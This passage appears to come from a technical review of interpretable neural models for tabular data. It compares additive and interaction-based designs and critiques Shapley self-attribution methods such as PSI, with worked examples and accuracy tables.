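where the curves $o_{ik}$ depend on $x_i$ alone. The weights $r_{ik}$ are positive, add up to 1, and depend on the embeddings of all the features. The prediction is a constant plus the sum of the contributions.

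At 8 am, one curve for the hour might give +246 rentals and another −122. If the weights are 75% and 25%, the hour contributes +154. The weighted average always stays between −122 and +246, whatever values the other features take. A plot can therefore show a lower and an upper bound on each feature's contribution, and these bounds hold even for combinations of features that never appeared in training.

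These bounds don't capture all of a feature's influence. For example, if $y=x_1x_2$ with both features between −1 and 1, the model can give $x_1$ the two curves $2x_1$ and $-2x_1$, with weights $(2+x_2)/4$ and $(2-x_2)/4$. Their weighted average is $x_1x_2$. The feature $x_2$ needs no curve of its own, so its contribution and both its bounds can be zero everywhere. Someone reading its plot would conclude that $x_2$ does nothing, even though it determines the sign of the outcome.

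The bounds apply only to a feature's own term, but a feature also affects the prediction by changing the weights in other terms. The largest possible effect of changing a patient's blood pressure is the largest change in its own term plus the sum of the gaps between the bounds of every other feature at that patient's values. Xiong and colleagues provide interaction plots, which help, but the single-feature plots alone don't give this total.

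The bounds also require separate embeddings. The tuned models used layer normalisation on five of six datasets, which keeps the embeddings separate only if the program normalises each feature's units on their own.

A penalty on the differences between a feature's curves controls how far the model can depart from a GAM. On California house prices, the error was 0.451 with a weak penalty and 0.582 with one strong enough to make the model additive. When the choice among a feature's curves depended only on that feature, the error was 0.553, about the same as for other additive models. The improvement therefore came from the interactions and not from having more curves.

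### The designs compared

| Design | What may mix | Where | What can be stated about one feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | Nothing | Only in the final sum | Its whole contribution, as one curve |
| GA2M, EBM with pairs | Selected pairs | In separate pair terms | Its curve and a heat map for each of its pairs, with a unique split after purification |
| NIT | Groups of up to $K$ features | Inside separate blocks | Which features it may interact with; its effects can be plotted if $K\le2$ |
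| NAMformer | All features | In a transformer after the embeddings | Roughly, the average outcome at each of its values |
| NIMO | All features | In the corrections to the coefficients | Its exact effect when all other features are average |
| Neural additive experts | All features | In the weights that choose between curves | Bounds on its own term, but not on its effect through other terms |
| MENN with an ordinary network | All features | In every layer after the embeddings | Its embedding depends on it alone, but it has no separate contribution |

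Pair terms are the strongest option for checking a deployed model, because the curves and heat maps are the complete model. NAMformer, NIMO and neural additive experts are more flexible, but readers can use each to answer just one narrow question, exactly or approximately, and have to remember which question it is. MENN has no readable term for a feature after the embeddings, so it relies on Shapley values.

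### How much accuracy interactions add

Xiong and colleagues compared neural additive experts with additive models, EBMs with pairs and XGBoost on the same data. Lower is better in the first two rows and higher is better in the rest.

| Dataset | NAM | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | Neural additive experts | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, error | 0.572 | 0.559 | 0.492 | 0.451 | 0.443 |
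| Release year of songs, squared error | 85.25 | 85.81 | 83.16 | 78.66 | 78.53 |
| Deaths in intensive care, AUC | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.847 | 0.844 |
| High income, AUC | 0.910 | 0.927 | 0.928 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Card fraud, AUC | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.978 |

Interactions clearly matter for house prices. For songs, the improvement is consistent but small in practice, with the typical error falling from about 9.3 years to 8.9. For income, the EBM without pairs already matches XGBoost. For intensive care and card fraud, the differences are similar to or smaller than the variation between test splits.

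Lou and colleagues' results vary just as much. On a letter classification task, the GAM was wrong 17.8% of the time, GA2M 8.6% and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) 6.2%. On a physics dataset, the error rates were 28.8%, 28.2% and 28.5%, in the same order. GA2M beat the random forest on three of the ten datasets, including this one. Lou and colleagues suggest that functions of many features are hard to estimate from limited data, so a restricted model can gain more from its stability than it loses by ignoring complex interactions.

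An interaction can be important even if modeling it barely improves average accuracy. If two drugs are dangerous only when taken together and 1% of patients take both, a model without the interaction could have almost the same AUC as one that includes it. Pair terms are therefore worth testing even when a GAM scores well, particularly for pairs of features that an expert already suspects interact.

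## Removing features and computing Shapley values from the embeddings

MENN has no curves or heat maps to read, so in Ketenci and colleagues' method, the network that mixes the embeddings outputs one number per feature. The numbers add up to the prediction, and training pushes each one towards the feature's Shapley value. They called the method the Variational Shapley Network in the 2024 version and renamed it probabilistic Shapley inference (PSI) in the revision.

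### The Shapley formula

Let $v(S)$ be the model's prediction when it can see only the features in the set $S$, minus its prediction when it sees nothing. Write $D$ for the set of all $d$ features. The Shapley value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big).$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when feature $j$ is added to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all $d!$ feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. With three features, the weight is 1/3 when $S$ is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when it contains only one of them.

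For the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ at $(3,2)$, with hidden features set to zero, $v$ is 3 with only $x_1$ visible, 0 with only $x_2$ visible and 1 with both. The formula again gives Shapley values of 2 for $x_1$ and −1 for $x_2$.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing up a prediction that has all four of these properties:

- The values add up to $v(D)$ (efficiency).
- Two features that always add the same amount get the same value (symmetry).
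- A feature that never changes $v$ gets zero (the dummy property).
- The values for a sum of two models are the sums of their values (additivity).

All four are statements about $v$, so they don't determine what the model should predict when a feature is absent. The calculation is also still large, because 20 features have about a million subsets and each subset needs its own prediction for each patient.

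### Replacing an embedding with a baseline

A network with an input for body temperature needs a number there even when the temperature is unknown. Entering 0 degrees would suggest a dead patient, and entering 37 would suggest a healthy one. A common remedy is to enter a value outside the range of the data and add an input that marks the feature as missing.

PSI makes the replacement after the embedding step. It keeps a learned baseline embedding $b_j$ for each feature and uses

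$$z'_j=\begin{cases}z_j(x_j)&\text{if feature }j\text{ is visible}\\ b_j&\text{if it is hidden.}\end{cases}$$

The temperature embedding $(\mathrm{ReLU}(37-t),\mathrm{ReLU}(t-37))$ always has at least one zero component. A baseline of $(1,1)$ would therefore differ from the embedding of every real temperature, and later layers could distinguish it from them.

The switch between $z_j$ and $b_j$ is an input mask applied to the embeddings. It relies on the weight masks, which ensure that each feature affects the rest of the model only through its own embedding. Replacing the embedding for blood pressure, for example, hides that feature completely.

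The model then combines the $d$ vectors into one vector of the same size as a single embedding:

$$u=a+\sum_j z'_jA_j.$$

With 20 features and 50-dimensional embeddings, this step reduces 1,000 numbers to 50. An ordinary network takes in $u$ and outputs a contribution $c_j$ for each feature. Multiplying the contributions by the input mask sets them to zero for hidden features, so the total is zero when every feature is hidden.

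None of this makes $v(S)$ a sensible prediction. *Towards Faithful Neural Network Intrinsic Interpretation with Shapley Additive Self-Attribution* (Sun, Zhu and Xiong, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts well from complete inputs and outputs 0 whenever any feature is missing. The last feature added in any ordering then gets all the credit, so every Shapley value is $v(D)/d$, which describes the model correctly but is useless to a reader.

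PSI avoids this by hiding features at random throughout training while still training the model to predict the true outcome. It keeps each feature with a probability of 1/2 or 2/3, or draws the visible set according to the Shapley weights. A model given only age minimises its squared error by predicting the average outcome for patients of that age. More generally, the prediction from a subset $S$ of the features should approach $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_S]$, the average outcome among patients who share the visible values. Ketenci proves this for regression with a flexible enough network. For yes-or-no outcomes, the proof also assumes that PSI's approximation to the hidden log-odds becomes accurate.

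Before training, Ketenci used means or medians to fill in measurements that a hospital never took. A baseline embedding seems like a natural alternative, but because features are removed at random during training, it learns to represent "unknown". A real measurement is often missing because a doctor saw no need for the test, as with PFratio, so these gaps might need a separate vector.

### A distribution for each contribution

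PSI treats a feature's contribution to one patient's outcome as a random number $s_j$:

$$s_j\sim\mathcal N\big(\phi_j(x),\sigma_j^2(x)\big),\qquad y=\phi_0+\sum_j s_j+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_0^2).$$

The contributions are centred on the Shapley values, $\phi_0$ is the average outcome, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that no feature explains. For a yes-or-no outcome, $y$ is the log-odds. The contributions' variances add, so the sum of two contributions with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4 has a standard deviation of 0.5 before adding $\varepsilon$.

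These variances describe scatter in the outcomes. If medical bills vary more among smokers than among non-smokers, the variance for smoking can be larger for smokers, and collecting more data won't shrink it. A narrow interval therefore isn't evidence that the network has found the right Shapley value. Ketenci contrasts this with post-hoc methods whose error bars measure the error from sampling too few subsets.

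### The training objective

For each patient, training maximises

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\beta\sum_j\frac{(\phi_j-c_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}.$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions with realistic variances, and it depends on the contributions only through their sum. In the ReLU example, contributions of $(1,0)$, $(2,-1)$ and $(3,-2)$ all add up to 1, so they fit the data equally well. Only the second term, weighted by $\beta$, distinguishes between them. Here $\phi_j$ is the Shapley value computed from the network's own predictions on subsets.

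The penalty comes from variational inference, which approximates a distribution that is hard to work with by a simpler one and penalises the difference between them, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two normal distributions with the same variance $\sigma_j^2$, this divergence is the squared difference between their means divided by $2\sigma_j^2$. The 2024 version centred the model on $c_j$ and the approximation on $\phi_j$, and the revision swapped them, which doesn't change the penalty.

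The contributions $c_j$ add up to $v(D)$ by construction, and the Shapley values do too, by the efficiency property. We can therefore compute the first term with one forward pass, without computing any Shapley values.

Because the penalty divides by the variance, it is weaker where outcomes are noisy. The network can also reduce the penalty by assigning more variance to a feature whose contribution is far from its Shapley value. The first term discourages this because it penalizes a total variance larger than the scatter in the data.

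### Sampling two subsets instead of all of them

PSI estimates the penalty from one random feature $j$ per patient. It draws a subset $S$ of the other features, with probabilities given by the Shapley weights, and computes $X=v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)$. On average, $X$ equals the Shapley value $\phi_j$.

Squaring $X-c_j$ would spoil this, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X-c_j)^2\big]=(\phi_j-c_j)^2+\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

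In the ReLU example, $X$ is 3 or 1 for the first feature. Even with the correct contribution of 2, the squared error is always 1. This error would be harmless if $X$ came from a fixed model, but here the same network produces both $X$ and $c_j$. Training could therefore lower the penalty by removing the interaction, so that $x_1$ adds the same amount to every subset.

Ketenci and colleagues solved this in 2024 with two independent subsets and the product

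$$(X_1-c_j)(X_2-c_j),$$

whose average is exactly $(\phi_j-c_j)^2$. At $c_1=2$ the factors are 1 or −1, and the products average zero. They also block the gradient through one factor, which halves the pull on the contributions without changing its direction.

The thesis puts an absolute value around the product, and this seems to be a mistake. The average is then $(\mathbb{E}|X-c_j|)^2$, which is smallest when $c_j$ is the median of $X$, whereas the Shapley value is the mean. In the ReLU example:

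| Contributions | Product, first feature | Absolute product, first feature |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| $(2,-1)$, the Shapley values | 0 | 1 |
| $(3,-2)$ | 1 | 1 |

The second feature gives the same pattern. The absolute-value penalty is the same for all three splits, and it again creates pressure to remove the interaction.

Ketenci argues that the absolute value only rescales the penalty, by a factor of $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the probability that $X$ exceeds $c_j$. The derivation assumes that the average of $X$ is the same whether $X$ is above or below $c_j$, which can't be right. At $c_1=1.5$, the true squared gap is 0.25. The derivation gives an average of 0, but the actual average is 1. If the code follows the printed formula, the revised method can't reliably find Shapley values when features interact. If features are independent and don't interact, $X$ is the same for every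 subset and the problem doesn't occur.

With either formula, one training step needs five predictions: one for the outcome and four for the two pairs of subsets. A plain network runs in full for each. MENN can compute the embeddings once and swap in baselines, so only the mixing and the later layers run again. After training, one pass gives the prediction and every contribution.

### Why the variance network sees so little

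A second network computes $\sigma_j$. Its inputs are the embedding of feature $j$ (or its baseline) and the contribution $c_j$, after some processing. It doesn't receive the other embeddings.

Ketenci and colleagues restrict the inputs to the network for each $\sigma_j$ because the data determine only the total variance. Suppose the noise in an outcome grows with $x_2$. If the network for $\sigma_1$ took $x_2$ as an input, it could attribute all that noise to $x_1$, and the predictions would be just as good. The penalty determines how the means are split among features, but nothing comparable determines how the variances are split. They allow $c_j$ as an input because a feature's Shapley value can differ between patients who share the same value of that feature.

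The split of the total variance is still ambiguous, because adding a constant to $\sigma_1^2$ and subtracting it from $\sigma_2^2$ leaves the total unchanged, much as shifting two curves in opposite directions does in a GAM. The contribution $c_j$ also depends on all the visible features, so it can carry some information about them into the variance.

The program blocks gradients from the variance network to the embeddings and contributions. Otherwise, training might distort a feature's embedding, such as the one for age, to improve an error bar. Ketenci and colleagues found that blocking these gradients helped in practice.

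### Tests on simulated data

To test the masks, Ketenci and colleagues trained the same method with MENN and with a plain network. The plain network received an out-of-range value for each hidden feature and an indicator that marked it as hidden. They used five simulated datasets, each with 8,000 examples and three features spread evenly between −4 and 4. The thesis repeated the comparison with the revised method. The table gives the lowest error over four penalty strengths:

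| Simulated dataset | MENN, 2024 | Plain, 2024 | MENN, 2025 | Plain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.640 | 0.582 | 0.599 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.071 |
| 3 | 0.097 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.174 |
| 4 | 0.665 | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.660 |
| 5 | 0.389 | 0.439 | 0.416 | 0.431 |

MENN outperformed the alternatives in every comparison. In both versions, the gap is clearest on the third dataset, where every pair of features interacts. On the fourth dataset in the 2024 version and the first in the 2025 version, the gap is either small compared with the variation between data splits or only about twice that variation.

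Ketenci and colleagues also found that, with some features hidden, outcomes drawn from MENN were closer to the real data than those drawn from the other models. They weighted each subset of features as the Shapley formula does. A plain network did worse without indicators than with them.

Ketenci attributes the advantage to placing baselines in a learned space, but the experiment also changes how the features are processed before they mix. A plain network with indicators already has something like a baseline embedding. In its first layer, a visible feature adds $x_jw_j+r_j$ to the units' sums, where $w_j$ and $r_j$ are learned vectors, and a hidden one adds a different constant vector. But the plain network lacks a nonlinear embedding of each feature. Such an embedding should help a lot with the simulated outcomes, which include terms like $\cos(5x_2)$ and $\sin(100/x_1)$. Testing a network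 with nonlinear embeddings and input-space baselines would separate the two explanations.

The Shapley penalty can increase error. On the third dataset in the revised version, MENN's error rose from 0.120 with a weak penalty to 1.118 with the strongest, which was worse than the plain network's 0.897. In the 2024 version, it rose from 0.097 to 0.265. The absolute value in the revised penalty makes it penalize interactions, which would raise the error, though other settings may also have changed between the versions. On the fourth dataset, the strongest penalty gave the best result.

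Ketenci used the first dataset, where the outcome is a sum of three noisy curves, to test whether PSI's contributions match the true Shapley values. The contributions closely followed the true curves and had the right noise pattern for each feature, including almost none for the third. Getting the variances right is a real success, because PSI was not given the separate contributions. But the features were independent and did not interact, so each Shapley value was a centred curve that a NAM could also learn. This is also the case in which the absolute value does no harm.

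A second check uses the fact that the Shapley values of each feature average zero over the data. The 2024 plots show the sum over all features, which approaches zero during training. But that sum averages zero whenever $\phi_0$ matches the average prediction, regardless of how the network divides the prediction among the features. Ketenci acknowledges that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that PSI does not force the contributions to equal the Shapley values.

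### Accuracy on real data

Both versions used the same real datasets, except that the revision left out three. The first seven rows give errors, so lower is better. The last four give the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better.

| Dataset | PSI, 2024 | PSI, 2025 | EBM | Ordinary network | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's severity | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.195 | 0.111 | 0.063 |
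| Medical expenses | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.467 | 0.454 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| Robot arm | 0.285 | – | 0.326 | 0.225 | 0.345 |
| Greenhouse gases | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.153 | 0.256 | 0.150 |
| Wine quality | 0.474 | – | 0.508 | 0.444 | 0.433 |
| Aircraft elevators | 0.350 | – | 0.385 | 0.341 | 0.373 |
| Credit risk | 0.774 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.773 |
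| Spam | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.967 | 0.981 |
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.869 | 0.872 | 0.872 | 0.860 | 0.874 |
| High income | 0.795 | 0.803 | 0.825 | 0.788 | 0.831 |

In 2024, the method beat the EBM on six datasets, tied on two and lost on three. Ketenci and colleagues called this a clear advantage and attributed it to the method's ability to use all interactions at once. In the revision, PSI won on two datasets, tied on four and lost on two. PSI had beaten the EBM on all three datasets missing from the revision, although the ordinary network had beaten PSI on each of them. The thesis claims more modestly that PSI is on a par with other interpretable models and with strong black-box ones. The table mostly supports this, except on greenhouse gases and income.

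The largest win, on the Parkinson's data, calls for some caution because the 5,875 voice recordings come from only 42 patients. If recordings of one patient are in both the training and test sets, a model could score well by recognising the patient. Flexible interactions would help a model do this, whereas an EBM would do it poorly.

These scores are also limited as evidence about masks. The revised search over settings could choose a plain network instead of MENN, so some of the 2025 scores may come from networks without masks. The search for EBMs covered only two settings, both for averaging over resampled data, while PSI's covered ten that could vary. Neither comparison included a NAM. The revised PSI beat the ordinary network on five of eight datasets, tied on two and lost on one, so splitting predictions into contributions doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much.

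### Using the intervals

Ketenci suggests ranking features by $c_j+k\sigma_j$ and increasing $k$ from 0 to 2, so that features with large and variable contributions move up. One test divided images of handwritten digits into patches and turned each patch into one number, which served as a feature. Separate models recognised the digits 0, 2, 4 and 8.

With $k=0$, the model for 0 assigned the most credit to the hollow centre of the digit, but the credit moved to the strokes with $k=2$. Precision, the share of credit that falls on ink, rose with $k$ for 0, 2 and 4 and levelled off at around $k=2$. For 8, it fell above $k=2$.

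An empty centre is strong evidence that a digit is a 0 and not an 8, although Ketenci calls the credit it receives spurious. Explanations can do well on the test by looking like the digit, even if they don't describe what the model uses. Adding $2\sigma_j$ will also favour patches where the ink varies over patches that are always blank, whether or not the varying patches explain the prediction.

The other test concerned a patient in intensive care. Respiratory rate and heart rate ranked above lactate by average contribution, but lactate ranked first with $k=2$. A clinical expert agreed that the patient's lactate of 4.25 mmol/L pointed more directly to a life-threatening condition than a respiratory rate of 32.5 breaths per minute. The second ranking could be useful as a list of possible dangers. However, the test covered only one patient, and a noisy feature would rise in this ranking even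 if it were unimportant.

### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Suppose a model computes $f(x)=x_1$, and both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8. The model never uses $x_2$. With $x_1$ hidden, though, the best prediction from $x_2$ is $\mathbb{E}[x_1\mid x_2]=0.8x_2$. So

$$v(\{1\})=x_1,\qquad v(\{2\})=0.8x_2,\qquad v(\{1,2\})=x_1,$$

and the Shapley values are

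$$\phi_1=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12(x_1-0.8x_2)=x_1-0.4x_2,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8x_2)+\tfrac12\cdot0=0.4x_2.$$

The model predicts 0 for a patient with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=2$, where the first feature contributes −0.8 and the second contributes 0.8. Raising $x_2$ to 3 would change both contributions but leave the prediction at 0.

This is conditional removal, which averages over patients who share the visible values and is the goal of PSI's training. The masks make no difference because they control which feature an embedding comes from, and here the embedding of $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$. The dummy property still holds because $x_2$ changes the prediction when $x_1$ is hidden.

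Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, list two alternatives: baseline removal, which sets hidden features to fixed values, and marginal removal, which draws them from the data independently of the visible features. With marginal removal, $v(\{2\})=\mathbb{E}[x_1]=0$. In this example, both methods give $\phi_1=x_1$ and $\phi_2=0$.

Sun and colleagues argue for the conditional kind. If features depend on one another, marginal removal builds patients who couldn't exist, such as a five-year-old with the medical history of a pensioner, and the model's predictions for them are unreliable. To see how this can distort an explanation, compare $f$ with

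$$g(x)=x_1+10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-3).$$

In real data, $x_1-x_2$ exceeds 3 for about one patient in a million, so no ordinary test would distinguish $g$ from $f$. When the program draws the features separately, the difference exceeds 3 in about one case in 59. For a patient at $(2,2)$, marginal removal gives contributions of 2 and 0 under $f$, but about 2.37 and −0.46 under $g$. The conditional values are practically the same for both models.

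The argument for marginal removal is that an explanation of a model should describe that model. Rudin's objection to ProPublica's analysis also applies to conditional removal, which can give credit to race in a model that ignores race, if race correlates with age and criminal history. When two features are identical, conditional removal gives each half the credit whichever one the model uses, so an auditor couldn't tell from the credit whether a lender's model uses a certain one of those columns. Adding an irrelevant column to the table can also change the credit of all the others.

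I think the right approach depends on the purpose. Someone checking a deployed model wants to know what the calculation uses. Marginal removal comes closer to showing that, provided they watch for impossible combinations of feature values, but changing the feature and running the model again is often better. Someone who wants to know what a measurement reveals about a patient has good reason to count the information it carries about other features. PSI's contributions fit this second use, and it would be a mistake to read them as the effects of changing a feature.

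MENN could also support marginal removal. Since each embedding depends on one feature, a program can combine one patient's age embedding with another's blood pressure embedding and run only the later layers. But PSI trains its contributions against conditional removal, so it would need a different penalty for marginal removal. The simulated tests can't show how much the choice between them matters, because all their features were independent, and the two kinds of removal agree in that case.

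### Other models that compute their own Shapley values

FastSHAP, an earlier method by Jethani and colleagues, leaves the predictor alone and trains a second network to explain it. For random subsets, the second network minimises

$$\Big(v(S)-\sum_{j\in S}c_j(x)\Big)^2.$$

For a fixed predictor, the best answer is the Shapley values, provided the subsets are suitably weighted and the contributions add up to the prediction. Explaining a new patient then takes one pass. Ketenci points out a drawback, which is that several networks must be trained in sequence. However, the explanations can't reduce the predictor's accuracy.

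ViaSHAP, by Alkhatib and colleagues, uses the same kind of loss but has one network that predicts by adding up the feature contributions it computes, as PSI does. It has no variances. By default, it hides features using baseline removal, so it would normally give an unused feature no credit. The standard version samples 32 subsets per example. On 25 tabular datasets, the best versions performed about as well as leading methods, and their explanations were significantly more accurate than FastSHAP's.

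Alkhatib and colleagues prove that the best solution to their Shapley loss gives exact Shapley values. But in the ReLU example, the loss at the exact values $(2,-1)$ is 1 for each single-feature subset. Since the predictor is part of the same network, training can reduce the loss further by weakening the interaction. The signed product of 2024 avoids this. The accuracy results suggest that the effect is small in practice.

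SASANet, the model of Sun and colleagues, has two parts. The first adds the features in a random order and learns how much each changes the prediction, given those before it. It trains on subsets of the features as well as complete examples, so its predictions approach conditional averages. The second part learns to match these changes, averaged over many orders, and the sum of its outputs is the final prediction. It can safely be trained with a squared error because it can't alter its targets. The guarantee that its outputs converge to Shapley values assumes flexible networks and enough sampled orders. Like MENN, SASANet first embeds each feature separately, using small single-input networks for numbers and tables for categories.

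Gaussian processes offer another way to put a distribution on Shapley values. A Gaussian process describes uncertainty about a function by giving its values at any set of points a joint normal distribution. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of such values or their averages, so it is normally distributed too. GP-SHAP (Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic, 2023) uses this to explain a model after fitting it. Its uncertainty comes from not knowing the function, so it shrinks as data accumulate, while the variances in PSI settle at the level of the noise.

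For some functions the sum over subsets isn't needed at all. If the features are independent and the function is a sum of purified terms, each for one group of features, the Shapley value has the closed form

$$\phi_j=\sum_{T\ni j}\frac{f_T(x_T)}{|T|},$$

where the sum runs over the groups that contain $j$. Each interaction is shared equally among its features, so for $x_1x_2$ with means of zero, both get $x_1x_2/2$. A GA2M has only single features and pairs, so its Shapley values under these conditions are each feature's curve plus half of each of its heat maps.
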